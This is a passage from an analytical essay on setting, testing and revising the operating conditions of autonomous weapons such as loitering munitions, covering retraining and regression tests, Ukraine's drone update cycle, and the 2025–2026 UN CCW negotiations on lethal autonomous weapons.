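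Alternatively, the crew could approve each shot, though they might have only seconds to understand the situation. Boulanin and colleagues quote a Patriot commander who, after the 2003 shootdowns, described this problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### An enemy who triggers the stop

An enemy who learns the stopping rules can trigger them by burning tyres beside the road or parking a bus next to his tanks, as well as by jamming. A soldier who needs the convoy destroyed may then see a munition that obeys its limits as worse than one without limits.

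Enemies already interfere with ordinary weapons, for example by using smoke to defeat a laser-guided bomb. Armies have not taken this to mean that the bomb should explode wherever it lands. The ICRC uses this comparison to argue that users must understand how an autonomous weapon reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures before they can lawfully use it.

Stopping also reduces military effectiveness less than it first appears to, because a jammed munition already works less well. Suppose the brigade launches 20 munitions and 14 turn back because of jamming. If those 14 had flown on, perhaps four in ten would have hit the convoy and one in ten something else. Under the stopping rule, the brigade then loses between 5 and 6 hits on the convoy and avoids 1 or 2 strikes on the wrong object.

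The rule about civilians creates a worse incentive. If munitions turn away from any target with a civilian vehicle within 300 metres, the enemy has a reason to keep civilian vehicles close to its own. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the enemy may do it anyway. Removing the limit would endanger those civilians, so the brigade probably has to accept the lost targets or attack by a more precise method.

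Graded responses are one remedy for enemy interference. In the table of fallbacks, a munition that loses its link holds fire for two minutes before it returns, so a short burst of jamming delays the mission without ending it. Graded responses also add complexity, because each degraded mode needs its own tests. At 299 runs per mode, three modes need 897 runs in a single set of conditions. The munition also spends longer in the air while its state is in doubt. An enemy may be able to exploit one of the modes, for instance if munitions that are holding fire circle within range of its guns.

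An armed force can also keep its thresholds secret, but this gives limited protection because the enemy can see when munitions turn back. If the enemy's jammer has 64 power settings and the munitions always react at the same one, he can find it in six flights by halving the range of possible settings each time. He can also skip the search and use full power. Varying the threshold at random would slow him down but would also make the munition less predictable for its own operator. Secrecy also causes problems within the force, since crews and legal reviewers need to know the limits they must apply.

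The remaining remedy is human override, where the operator looks at the situation and tells the munition to continue. This works well against a crude trick, such as a smoke pot in an otherwise clear field. But it requires a communications link, which the enemy is probably jamming, and the operator has to decide in the time available. Operators who have seen many false alarms may also start to override out of habit.

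When an operator overrides a stop, the system is still operating in conditions it wasn't tested for. The specification should list the stops that an operator may override and require the operator to record a reason each time. The list could include a stop for haze, provided the operator has a clear picture from another drone and selects the target vehicle personally. It should not include a stop for civilians near the target, because the operator's picture may not show people inside a bus.

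## Revising the conditions as systems and battlefields change

Recorded overrides are one sign that a limit may be wrong. If operators override the haze stop 40 times in a month, and the software would have chosen the same vehicle as the operators each time, the visibility limit may be too strict. But 40 agreements in a row could still occur if the software disagreed with operators about 7% of the time, so they justify new tests but not yet a new limit. The revision rule, the fourth part of a specification, sets out who may act on such evidence and what must happen first.

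### What puts a specification out of date

| What changes | Example | Limits until testers have new results | When they may widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Engineers retrain the recogniser | The old version keeps its limits, and the new one may not attack autonomously | When the new version passes its own tests |
| Sensor | A thermal camera replaces the daylight camera | As for new software | When testers have flown the new camera |
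| Theatre or task | The brigade moves to a coastal town, or wants to attack lorries | Unchanged, so the town and the lorries stay outside | After tests and a legal review |
| The enemy | Tanks appear with cages welded on | Tighten at once | When the recogniser passes tests on altered tanks |
| An incident | A munition strikes a tractor | Tighten at once around the circumstances of the strike | When investigators know the cause and testers have checked the remedy |

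An armed force chooses the first three changes, so it can carry on as before until tests are complete, but it doesn't choose the last two. Once an enemy alters its tanks, the old test results no longer cover them, and leaving the limits unchanged amounts to authorising an untested use.

A system can fail in a new theatre even if nobody has modified it. The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 Russian jamming broke its links and shortened its range, as Skydio had warned. This account comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials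 and drone makers. A rule that required revising the conditions of use only when a system was modified would have missed this case.

A system's task can also change quietly. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System. It began as a tool for analysing video, and operators experimenting with it turned it into a targeting tool. The paper calls this "intention creep" and argues that the original legal review may no longer cover such a system.

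Incidents are harder to interpret, because some are expected even if the tests were accurate. A munition that strikes the wrong object in 1% of attacks, as measured in testing, has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attacks, so one wrong strike is weak evidence that the tests were wrong. Three would be strong evidence, because the chance of three or more is only 1.4%. Tightening the conditions after the first wrong strike is still sensible, since a software fault would affect every munition that runs the same software. The new restriction can be narrow, such as a ban on attacks near farm machinery, and it should end if investigators find that the cause was an out-of-date map.

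A commander can tighten the conditions of use within the hour because this needs no trials, but widening them takes weeks. Unless somebody regularly reviews the old restrictions, they will pile up until the munition is hardly usable.

### When a change is material

A material change is one large enough to require new testing or review. "Large enough" needs a definition. Let $q_v(c)$ be the rate at which software version $v$ strikes the wrong object in conditions $c$, and let $q_{\max}$ be the highest rate that the approving authority accepts. The authorisation is sound only while the evidence supports

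$$q_v(c) \le q_{\max} \quad \text{for every } c \in A.$$

A change is material if it means the existing evidence no longer supports the conditions of use. Enemy forces welding cages onto their tanks is a material change even if the system's software stays the same, while correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen is not.

The definition puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a change is minor. The American directive's clause on re-approving modified weapons leaves open which changes count as minor. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it doesn't define a substantial model update or specify how often to re-evaluate a model that developers keep retraining.

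Retraining is the first hard case, because a small change to the data can alter the network's behaviour on rare inputs. Suppose testers have 10,000 pictures, of which 50 show armoured ambulances. Version 4.2 classifies 9,500 correctly but mistakes 2 of the ambulances for tanks. Engineers then add pictures of tanks fitted with cages to the training data and retrain. Version 4.3 classifies 9,600 correctly but mistakes 20 ambulances for tanks, perhaps because the stretcher racks on their roofs look like cages. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but in this test the munition is ten times as likely to mistake an ambulance for a tank. Retraining can adjust every number in the network, so it seems right to treat every retraining as a material change until tests show otherwise.

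Small increases in error can also add up over several updates. Suppose a new version passes if its false-positive rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above that of the previous version. Ten updates could then double the rate from 2% to 4%, even though each one passed. On the road behind the front, where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the share of detections that are correct would fall from 32% to 19%.

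The remedy is to compare each version with the originally approved one as well as with its predecessor. If the total allowed rise is 0.5 percentage points and each update adds 0.2, the third update fails. Comparison with the original also needs fewer test pictures, because the accumulated change is larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, testers need to show each version a different set of about 64,000 pictures of civilian vehicles. For a rise from 2% to 4%, about 900 per version are enough.

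A system that learns during use is the most difficult case. A loitering munition has little time to learn, but a surveillance drone returns and could adjust its recogniser after every flight. After the first adjustment, $T$ no longer describes the network in use. Drones flown in different valleys would soon become different systems. An enemy could also manipulate what they learn, for example by driving lorries with plywood turrets past the cameras until the software learns to disregard turrets.

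It is simpler to have the drone only collect pictures, and have engineers at the base retrain the network, freeze it and hand it to the testers. Some adaptation in flight is harmless enough to authorise in advance. For instance, software that adjusts the camera's brightness within a tested range stays inside $T$ because testers can try both ends of the range.

### Regression tests and version control

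Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked still works. For a recogniser, the easiest method is to run the old and new versions on the same set of stored, labelled pictures and list every picture that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the ambulance example, the list would contain at least 18 ambulances, which testers would notice even though the overall score had improved.

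Replaying stored images has two weaknesses. A munition steers by what it recognises, so a new version may fly a different path and capture images that are not in the stored set, which makes some live or simulated flights necessary. Repeated tuning against the same set also leads to overfitting, so testers have to withhold some images from the developers and add new ones regularly.

Version control ties each result to the software that produced it. The munition's specification names version 4.2, but a version number is easy to get wrong. A digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from all the numbers in the network, is more reliable because changing any one of them changes the string. The launch computer calculates the fingerprint of the software on board and looks up the matching specification. If there is none, it blocks an autonomous launch. A brigade that stocks both versions 4.2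 and 4.3 then doesn't have to rely on tired crews to match each munition to the right limits.

The force should also keep the previous approved version ready to reinstall. This matters most where systems receive updates by radio. According to CSIS, Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, receives its upgrades remotely so that every station can recognise a new threat. A faulty upgrade could reach every station just as quickly. Sending it to a few stations first would limit the damage but delay the upgrade for the rest.

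### Expiry dates and stepwise widening

An expiry date on the conditions of use forces someone to review them even if only the enemy has changed. Version control doesn't help in that case, because it tracks only changes to the software.

The right interval depends on how fast things change. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that KrattWorks, an Estonian company, sent its first reconnaissance quadcopters to Ukraine in mid-2022 expecting to have about six months before it had to rethink them. Suppose changes that matter arrive at random, once every 180 days on average. The chance that at least one has arrived after $t$ days is

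$$1 - e^{-t/180}.$$

The chance that the evidence is outdated is therefore 15% after 30 days and 39% after 90. An authority that will tolerate a 10% chance of relying on outdated evidence should set the expiry date at 19 days. KrattWorks was guessing about a whole aircraft, so a real programme would have to use its own records to estimate how quickly evidence becomes outdated, with separate estimates for vehicles, jamming and decoys.

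Renewing an authorisation does not have to involve a full set of tests. An analyst can compare last week's pictures of enemy tanks with the test images and, if they match, renew the authorisation the same day. The main danger of expiry dates is that an authorisation will expire in the middle of a battle. The launch computer should give a week's warning, and after expiry the munition should remain usable with an operator choosing the target.

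Flight testing is a good model for widening the limits. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster each time, and engineers compare the measured vibration with their predictions before they allow the next increase in speed. A mismatch is a reason to stop even if the aircraft flew well, because it means the engineers no longer understand what will happen next.

Testers could lower the munition's visibility limit from 4 kilometres in the same way, a quarter of a kilometre at a time. If engineers predict that the recogniser will find 93% of tanks at the next step and it finds only 85%, the testers stop lowering the limit. The steps have to be small because no theory predicts a neural network's behaviour as reliably as aerodynamics predicts an aircraft's. Changing one variable at a time also doesn't show how the recogniser performs in combinations of conditions, such as haze over snow.

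The CSIS study describes two cases in which conditions of use were widened, one of them because the system had changed. At first, Skydio's newer drone could navigate without satellite signals only below 30 metres, because its cameras saw too few landmarks from higher up. The company improved the software using a large amount of its own data and raised the limit to 300 metres.

The other case is the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, whose 2024 demonstration in Ukraine had two stages. It first flew at a test range against seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Testing at the range first was sensible, but one success at the front is weak evidence, because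 at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software also want to improve their products without a full review each time. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. Some changes still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

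FDA's December 2024 edition of the same guidance, which the 2025 edition replaced, explained where the boundary lay.

| Change to a medical device | Treatment in the 2024 edition | Counterpart for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more data of the same type | Can be part of a plan | More pictures of the three named tank models |
| Input from another make of scanner | Can be part of a plan | Another make of the same type of camera |
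| A planned change that misses its test criteria | Probably needs a new application | A new version that fails its trials |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally needs review | An easier test for new versions |
| A new intended use | Cannot be part of a plan | Lorries as targets |

The FDA recommended that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It wanted makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, to guard against many small updates adding up to a large change. The plan had to give the expected frequency of updates and state whether all devices would change alike or adapt to local conditions. The agency was also willing to consider automatically installed updates, and suggested that makers limit how far those could go.

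The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally make the product legally "adulterated and misbranded". The agency could then seek its seizure, whereas no outside body can seize a defence ministry's munitions.

Much of this would also apply to weapons. An authority could approve in advance that engineers may retrain the recogniser every month on new pictures of the three named tanks, provided that each new version passes a fixed set of tests and mistakes no more ambulances for tanks than the original did. Senior officials would then not have to meet to approve routine updates.

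The analogy with medical software is weaker when an enemy adapts deliberately to defeat the system. Medical software also faces change, as when a hospital's patients grow older, and the FDA's 2024 edition mentioned data drift as a possible trigger for retraining, but these changes aren't attempts to fool the software. A plan works only for changes that its writer can describe beforehand, so an enemy has every reason to choose one that the writer left out, such as using inflatable tanks when the plan covers only cages.

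The acceptance tests also become outdated. Last year's pictures of enemy tanks may not be a fair test of a new version, whereas a hospital's labelled scans from last year usually are. A hospital can also usually keep the old version running while it waits for a review, but a brigade may find that the old version has stopped working.

A plan for a weapon should therefore cover routine retraining. It should also require tighter limits by default when the enemy does something the plan doesn't describe, until a person has reviewed the case.

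### Ukraine's update cycle

Ukraine is currently the hardest place to keep conditions of use up to date. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026), its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI.

Field data reach developers through shared platforms. The ministry has opened one, Brave1 Dataroom, to more than 100 companies. It focuses on aerial targets and contains daylight and thermal images taken in various weather. Another, Avengers Labs, offers 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from the army's DELTA combat system, and the ministry keeps adding more. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* relays a Reuters report on OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drones and has collected over two million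 hours since 2022.

These two collections suggest that labelling is the bottleneck, since it clearly lags far behind filming. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would be about 56 hours of continuous video, although the labelled frames presumably come from many separate moments and so are more varied than that suggests. Developers may get pictures of a new decoy the same day and still have to wait for someone to mark which tanks are real.

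Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers Labs finds 70% of the enemy equipment in the video it analyses, but gives no rate of false detections. If developers trained new models only on what the software had already found, those models would tend to miss the same things, so people have to search some of the footage without its help.

There is little documentation of how often these systems are updated. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers can retrain models quickly because the models and datasets are small, and that they often retrain target recognisers to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it gives no schedule. An update every two weeks is a plausible but unconfirmed assumption for a recogniser facing such countermeasures.

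There is even less public evidence on testing before release. The ministry describes how developers get data but not which tests a retrained model must pass. It says that military units are testing some products of its new Defence AI Center but gives no results. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found no unified vision for military AI and a focus on immediate tactical solutions. So each company probably decides for itself when a model is ready, though the military may have stricter rules that it keeps secret.

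The same software also goes into many aircraft. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module that dozens of manufacturers build into their drones. Another company, ZIR, takes several weeks to a month to fit its recognition kit to a new type of drone. A different camera angle or more vibration can change the images the software receives, so test results from one airframe don't fully apply to another.

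Human control over targeting makes fast updating in Ukraine less risky, because an operator can catch many of a new model's mistakes before the software takes over the flight. The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. In the systems that CSIS describes in most detail, the pilot finds the target and switches on the lock, and the software flies the last stretch. But ZIR and The Fourth Law both want their drones to find and attack targets without a pilot. If they succeed, updating models this quickly will carry much more risk.

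### 5,980 runs every two weeks

Suppose the approving authority wants evidence for 20 combinations of conditions. At 299 clean runs for each, the number derived earlier for a failure rate below 1%, a release needs

$$20 \times 299 = 5{,}980 \text{ runs.}$$

A range that manages 100 runs a day would take 60 days to finish testing. If engineers release a version every two weeks, four newer ones will have appeared by then. To keep up, the range would have to fly 427 runs a day, or about 155,000 a year. At a hypothetical $1,000 a run, testing would cost $6 million per release and $155 million a year.

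The test would also reject almost every system. A munition that strikes the wrong object once in 2,800 attacks has a 90% chance of passing for any one combination, but only a 12% chance of passing for all 20. To have a 90% chance of passing for all 20, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 57,000.

Repeated testing can also let a flawed system pass by luck. Suppose every release has the same weakness, with a failure rate of exactly 1% in one combination and almost none elsewhere. Each release has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 26 releases in a year passes is about 74%. A developer who keeps resubmitting will probably succeed, so testers should pool results for versions that share a weakness instead of starting afresh each time.

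### Fast updates or slow approval

The argument for speed is that an outdated system is also unsafe, both for civilians with caged vans and for soldiers facing caged tanks. Military and company interviewees quoted by CSIS say autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Some of them sell the technology, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a unit under attack.

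Assaad and Dorsey object to the software industry's habit of releasing early and repairing later, since a later update can't undo a strike on a family. They accept that test methods have to change for AI but reject the claim that AI has made those methods obsolete. They also think a single legal review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that change, and suggest continuous or repeated reviews.

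This example uses invented figures to compare the two positions. An old recogniser leads to wrong strikes in 0.5% of attacks, and enemy adaptation raises that rate by one percentage point every two weeks. A retrained version has a 90% chance of bringing the rate back to 0.5% and a 10% chance of having a rate of 20% because the retraining went badly wrong. The brigade can release the new version at once, keep the old one during 60 days of full testing, or spend one day testing the new version on 100 runs and reject it if five or more fail.

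| Policy | Average rate of wrong strikes over 60 days |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 2.5% |
| Keep the old version until the full tests end | 2.6% |
| Release after one day of tests, or keep the old version if it fails | 0.7% |

A single day of testing is better than either waiting or releasing an untested version, because a gross fault shows up quickly. Supporters of speed are right that waiting can be as dangerous as not testing, though waiting would do better, at 1.6%, if the enemy adapted half as fast.

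A short test is poor at finding faults that occur in only a small part of the authorised conditions. Suppose the new version fails 20% of the time in one of the 20 combinations and works well in the rest. Only five of the 100 runs would cover that combination, so the version would still pass the test about 98% of the time.

One way to reconcile the positions is to grant a new version its permissions one by one. Testers can fly 1,400 runs at the range in two weeks. They could use 1,196 of them on the four combinations that the brigade expects to need next and most of the remainder on the other 16, at 12 runs each. If the version passes, it may attack autonomously in those four. In the others, an operator has to choose each vehicle it attacks until the evidence is complete. If versions change every two weeks, that evidence will never be complete, so engineers have a reason to release less often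 and make each release worthwhile. Between releases, the brigade can still tighten the limits the day a new decoy appears.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a standing international forum, rather than a fixed treaty, to keep revising the standards for testing autonomous weapons. Governments would run the tests and could keep sensitive details secret. The forum might agree on how to compare versions of a system, or on which test images to withhold from developers. It would meet too rarely to rule on individual updates, and because membership would be voluntary, the states in the greatest hurry to field these weapons could stay out.

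The plan to have an operator choose the vehicle while tests continue fails if the enemy jams the radio link. Russian developers partly solved this problem with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The pilot can still see and choose the target while the next recogniser is being tested. The cable can snag or break, though, so the drone needs a fallback for a lost link. The developers probably turned to these drones in the hope of gaining an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reports that footage of the Lancet-3 munition showed it hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets.

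## International rules on operating conditions

An army that limits its munitions may suspect that it is the only one doing so. An international rule could place similar limits on its enemies, and it could take three forms:

- A common limit restricts every state's weapons in the same way, for instance by forbidding any autonomous weapon to search for targets for more than an hour.
- A duty to set limits obliges each state to restrict its own weapons but lets it choose how.
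- A duty to disclose obliges a state to tell others which limits it has set, or at least how it sets them.

Common limits are hard to write because autonomous weapons differ so much. A one-hour limit would be generous for the loitering munition but far too short for a ship's defensive gun, which may have to stay on for weeks. States could instead agree on a level of risk and derive the time limit from it. Suppose they accept a 10% chance that a civilian vehicle or vessel turns up during the search. On the country road with one civilian vehicle an hour, the munition could then search for about 6 minutes. Over waters that one civilian ship crosses each week, it could search for almost 18 hours. This rule makes more sense than a fixed time limit but is harder to enforce, because outsiders can time a search but can't check the brigade's estimate of the traffic.

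A duty to set limits can apply to every weapon, but a state can satisfy it with limits that restrict almost nothing. The munition's specification limits it to an area of 4 by 6 kilometres for 40 minutes. A state that allowed 200 by 200 kilometres for a week would also meet the duty, although area multiplied by time would be 420,000 times as large. If the state had to disclose its limits, others could see how little they restricted. But disclosure could also show an enemy how to make a munition turn back.

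Negotiators have spent most of their time on the second form.

### The draft of December 2025

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It regulates weapons through separate protocols, including one on landmines, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft throughout the talks. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five provisions that directly concern conditions of use.

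| What states should do | What it would mean for the munition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements | Covers the specification's rows on targets, area, duration and strikes | The figures, and all limits on weather, terrain and jamming |
| Keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects" | Requires a search box | The size of the box |
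| Ensure that the system can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention | The munition may not enlarge its box or add lorries to its targets | What counts as significant |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Requires an abort command or a timer | Whether anyone can call the munition back |
| Review modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects | A new recogniser probably needs a review | An unmodified munition that a brigade sends into a town |

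The first provision is meant to ensure that the people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. On a fair reading, a week-long search of 40,000 square kilometres fails this test in most places, because nobody can foresee what the munition will find. However, each state would decide whether its own use of the weapon passes.

The draft's biggest gap is its treatment of the environment. Nearly all its limits are what Boulanin and colleagues call controls on the weapon's parameters of use. It deals with surroundings mainly through testing, including realistic simulations of operational environments, and through one prohibition. The draft prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" in the circumstances. A brigade that launched the munition into untested haze might break that prohibition, though it could reply that it had anticipated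 the effects but been mistaken.

One reason states find circumstances hard to regulate, according to Singapore's delegate, is that a state can set mission parameters but can only anticipate the weather or the enemy's actions at the moment of engagement (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript of 1 September). The delegate was discussing the definition of LAWS, and the objection was fair because the text would have had users "determine" the circumstances. The objection is weaker against conditions of use, which require a state to name the weather in which the munition must stop. A state can do that without controlling the weather.

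Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked states to delete the word "significant" from the provision on modifications because it invites permissive readings. Without a qualifier, though, even trivial corrections would need a legal review. By 3 September 2026 the chair had replaced such words with "material" throughout his text. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of that day, that terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly clearer unless someone defines it, for instance by whether the old test results still support the authorised conditions after a modification.

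### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on the night of 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. The UN's disarmament office now lists the report among the meeting's documents (UNODA, 2026). Accounts from the chair, delegations, campaigners and journalists show which topics remained in the report. They are less reliable on the wording, because speech-recognition software produces the UN's transcripts and the other accounts paraphrase.

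*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives one detailed summary. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption, at which France listed topics that were missing.

| Provision in the December draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Survived |
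| Limit on the number of engagements | In the July draft, but absent from the summary by 日本時事新聞 |
| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July |
| Timely deactivation | Survived, but only where feasible |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Missing, according to France |
| Review of modified systems | Missing, according to France |

In December, the provision on mission parameters forbade the system only from making significant changes to them. By July the provision was stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Hours before the adoption, however, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still recording its view that one subparagraph allowed autonomous functions within parameters that a human had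 authorised. A week after the adoption, France counted the whole topic as unfinished. A weaker clause may therefore have survived, or the delegations may have deleted it on the evening of the adoption.

A munition that finds no target in its assigned area might widen the search by itself. Doing so would still break any area limit its users had set, but the agreed text may no longer require designers to make this impossible.

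The United States delegate acknowledged at the preparatory meeting that the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how to review modifications to systems. The states have therefore left out the revision rule of a conditions-of-use specification, which is the part that fast software updates make most urgent.

Other deletions were less visible but have wider effects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. Limits on duration and area make sense without those terms, but commanders must also authorise use only in conditions the munition was designed and tested for. A text that omits design and reliability gives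 them no reason to ask what those conditions are.

The chair made a smaller change of the same kind on 3 September. He explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so the text would require only that they *can* understand it. A manual that operators never read might meet that requirement, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

The report's definition also limits which cases its rules cover. According to 日本時事新聞, it leaves out cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target and the timing. In the debate on 1 September, Norway's delegate gave a particular convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road as an example of a group specific enough to leave out. So if the brigade names the convoy and the time of attack, the text may not cover its munition at all, even though the recogniser would still have to tell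 the armoured escorts from the commercial lorries in low light. The law of armed conflict would still apply, but the agreed limits on duration and area might not.

Three years of talks added little to the group's earlier list of limits. In its 2023 report, the group had already called on states to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. But all 128 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have now accepted a common description of the weapons and a link between such limits and human control.

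### The Review Conference

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh had to decide what to do with the report. It ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The proposals and the outcome, as 日本時事新聞 sets them out from the conference documents, were these:

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
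| Proposal among the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference also formally endorsed the September elements. The expert group's first session under the new mandate begins on 1 March 2027. The group must work by consensus, and its 2028 report is to recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open", A News reports.

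*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the perspective of a treaty supporter. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes a diplomat from a state that wants new law, who called the result disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

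For conditions of use, losing "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate is probably worse than losing "negotiate". States can reach a useful text without a mandate to "negotiate", but the group is no longer explicitly instructed to include restrictions in that text. The mandate does cover measures that help states apply existing law to LAWS. States could reintroduce limits on area and duration, and the review of modified systems, as measures of this kind.

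### Why the states disagree

Part of the dispute is whether new law is needed. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide on the forms and methods. States would then have a duty to set limits but no common standard for what those limits should be. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States also argued in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

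Austria replies that general law leaves too much room for interpretation. Its delegate warned the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and said the technology was moving too fast for more discussion without a negotiating mandate. Conditions of use give Austria's argument some support. Two armies can agree that attackers must limit an attack's effects, yet one lets its munitions operate for 40 minutes and the other for a week, and the disagreement stays hidden until a strike goes wrong.

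The second dispute is about legal form. In its November paper, the United States preferred a non-binding document because states can revise it as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. This is a good reason to keep a specific visibility threshold out of a treaty, since a new camera could make the figure obsolete within months, but a poor reason to reject a binding duty to set a threshold, test it and stop when conditions pass it, because that duty applies whatever camera is used. Negotiators could put the duties in a protocol and the figures in an annex that experts update. The American argument also assumes that states will follow a non-binding document.

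Before the September adoption, Türkiye went further than the United States, saying that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument and that references to control did not require constant direct human control. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want to accept that protocol's duties indirectly. It also rejected any reading of the report that required states to share source code or training data.

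China's position lies between these camps. It supports developing rules within the CCW, provided that every member agrees to the next step. In the debate on the definition, it pointed out that people have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators can't know the exact moment of engagement in advance. It feared that one proposed wording would bring many such weapons under the rules. China abstained on 29 October when a UN General Assembly committee voted on a call to begin negotiations. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea against.

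That majority can't force anything through the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. It could write a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, but South Africa and South Korea warned the preparatory meeting against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave many of the most advanced weapons outside its limits. It might still influence what manufacturers build, because some of their customers would be members.

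The ICRC wants common limits in addition to national ones. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, proposes two that the July draft lacked:

- No state may develop or use LAWS that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people.
- States may use LAWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

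The ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would not run a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists would acquire such weapons. Some targets, unlike tanks, can also change status before an autonomous weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service.

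In the fictional convoy, the second limit would let the munition choose between the two armoured escorts. It could not select the most valuable target, the commercial vehicle carrying air defence parts, because that vehicle is a military target only through its use. The limit covers only autonomous selection, so an operator with a working link could still pick the vehicle. If the enemy jams the link, the attackers have to let the vehicle go or use another weapon, and the objection about cruder alternatives such as unguided artillery applies again.

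Common limits of this kind, such as "tanks but not lorries", have advantages over numerical limits. They do not require an estimate of local traffic or become obsolete with a new camera, and a breach leaves physical evidence. An investigator who finds a burnt-out lorry has reason to ask who or what selected it as a target.

### Proposals outside the expert group

The ICRC first set out its position in 2021, when it asked for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on the rest. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the U.S. State Department launched in 2023, is instead a voluntary list of good practices for all military AI, including software that only advises people.

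| | ICRC, 2021 | Political Declaration, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 |
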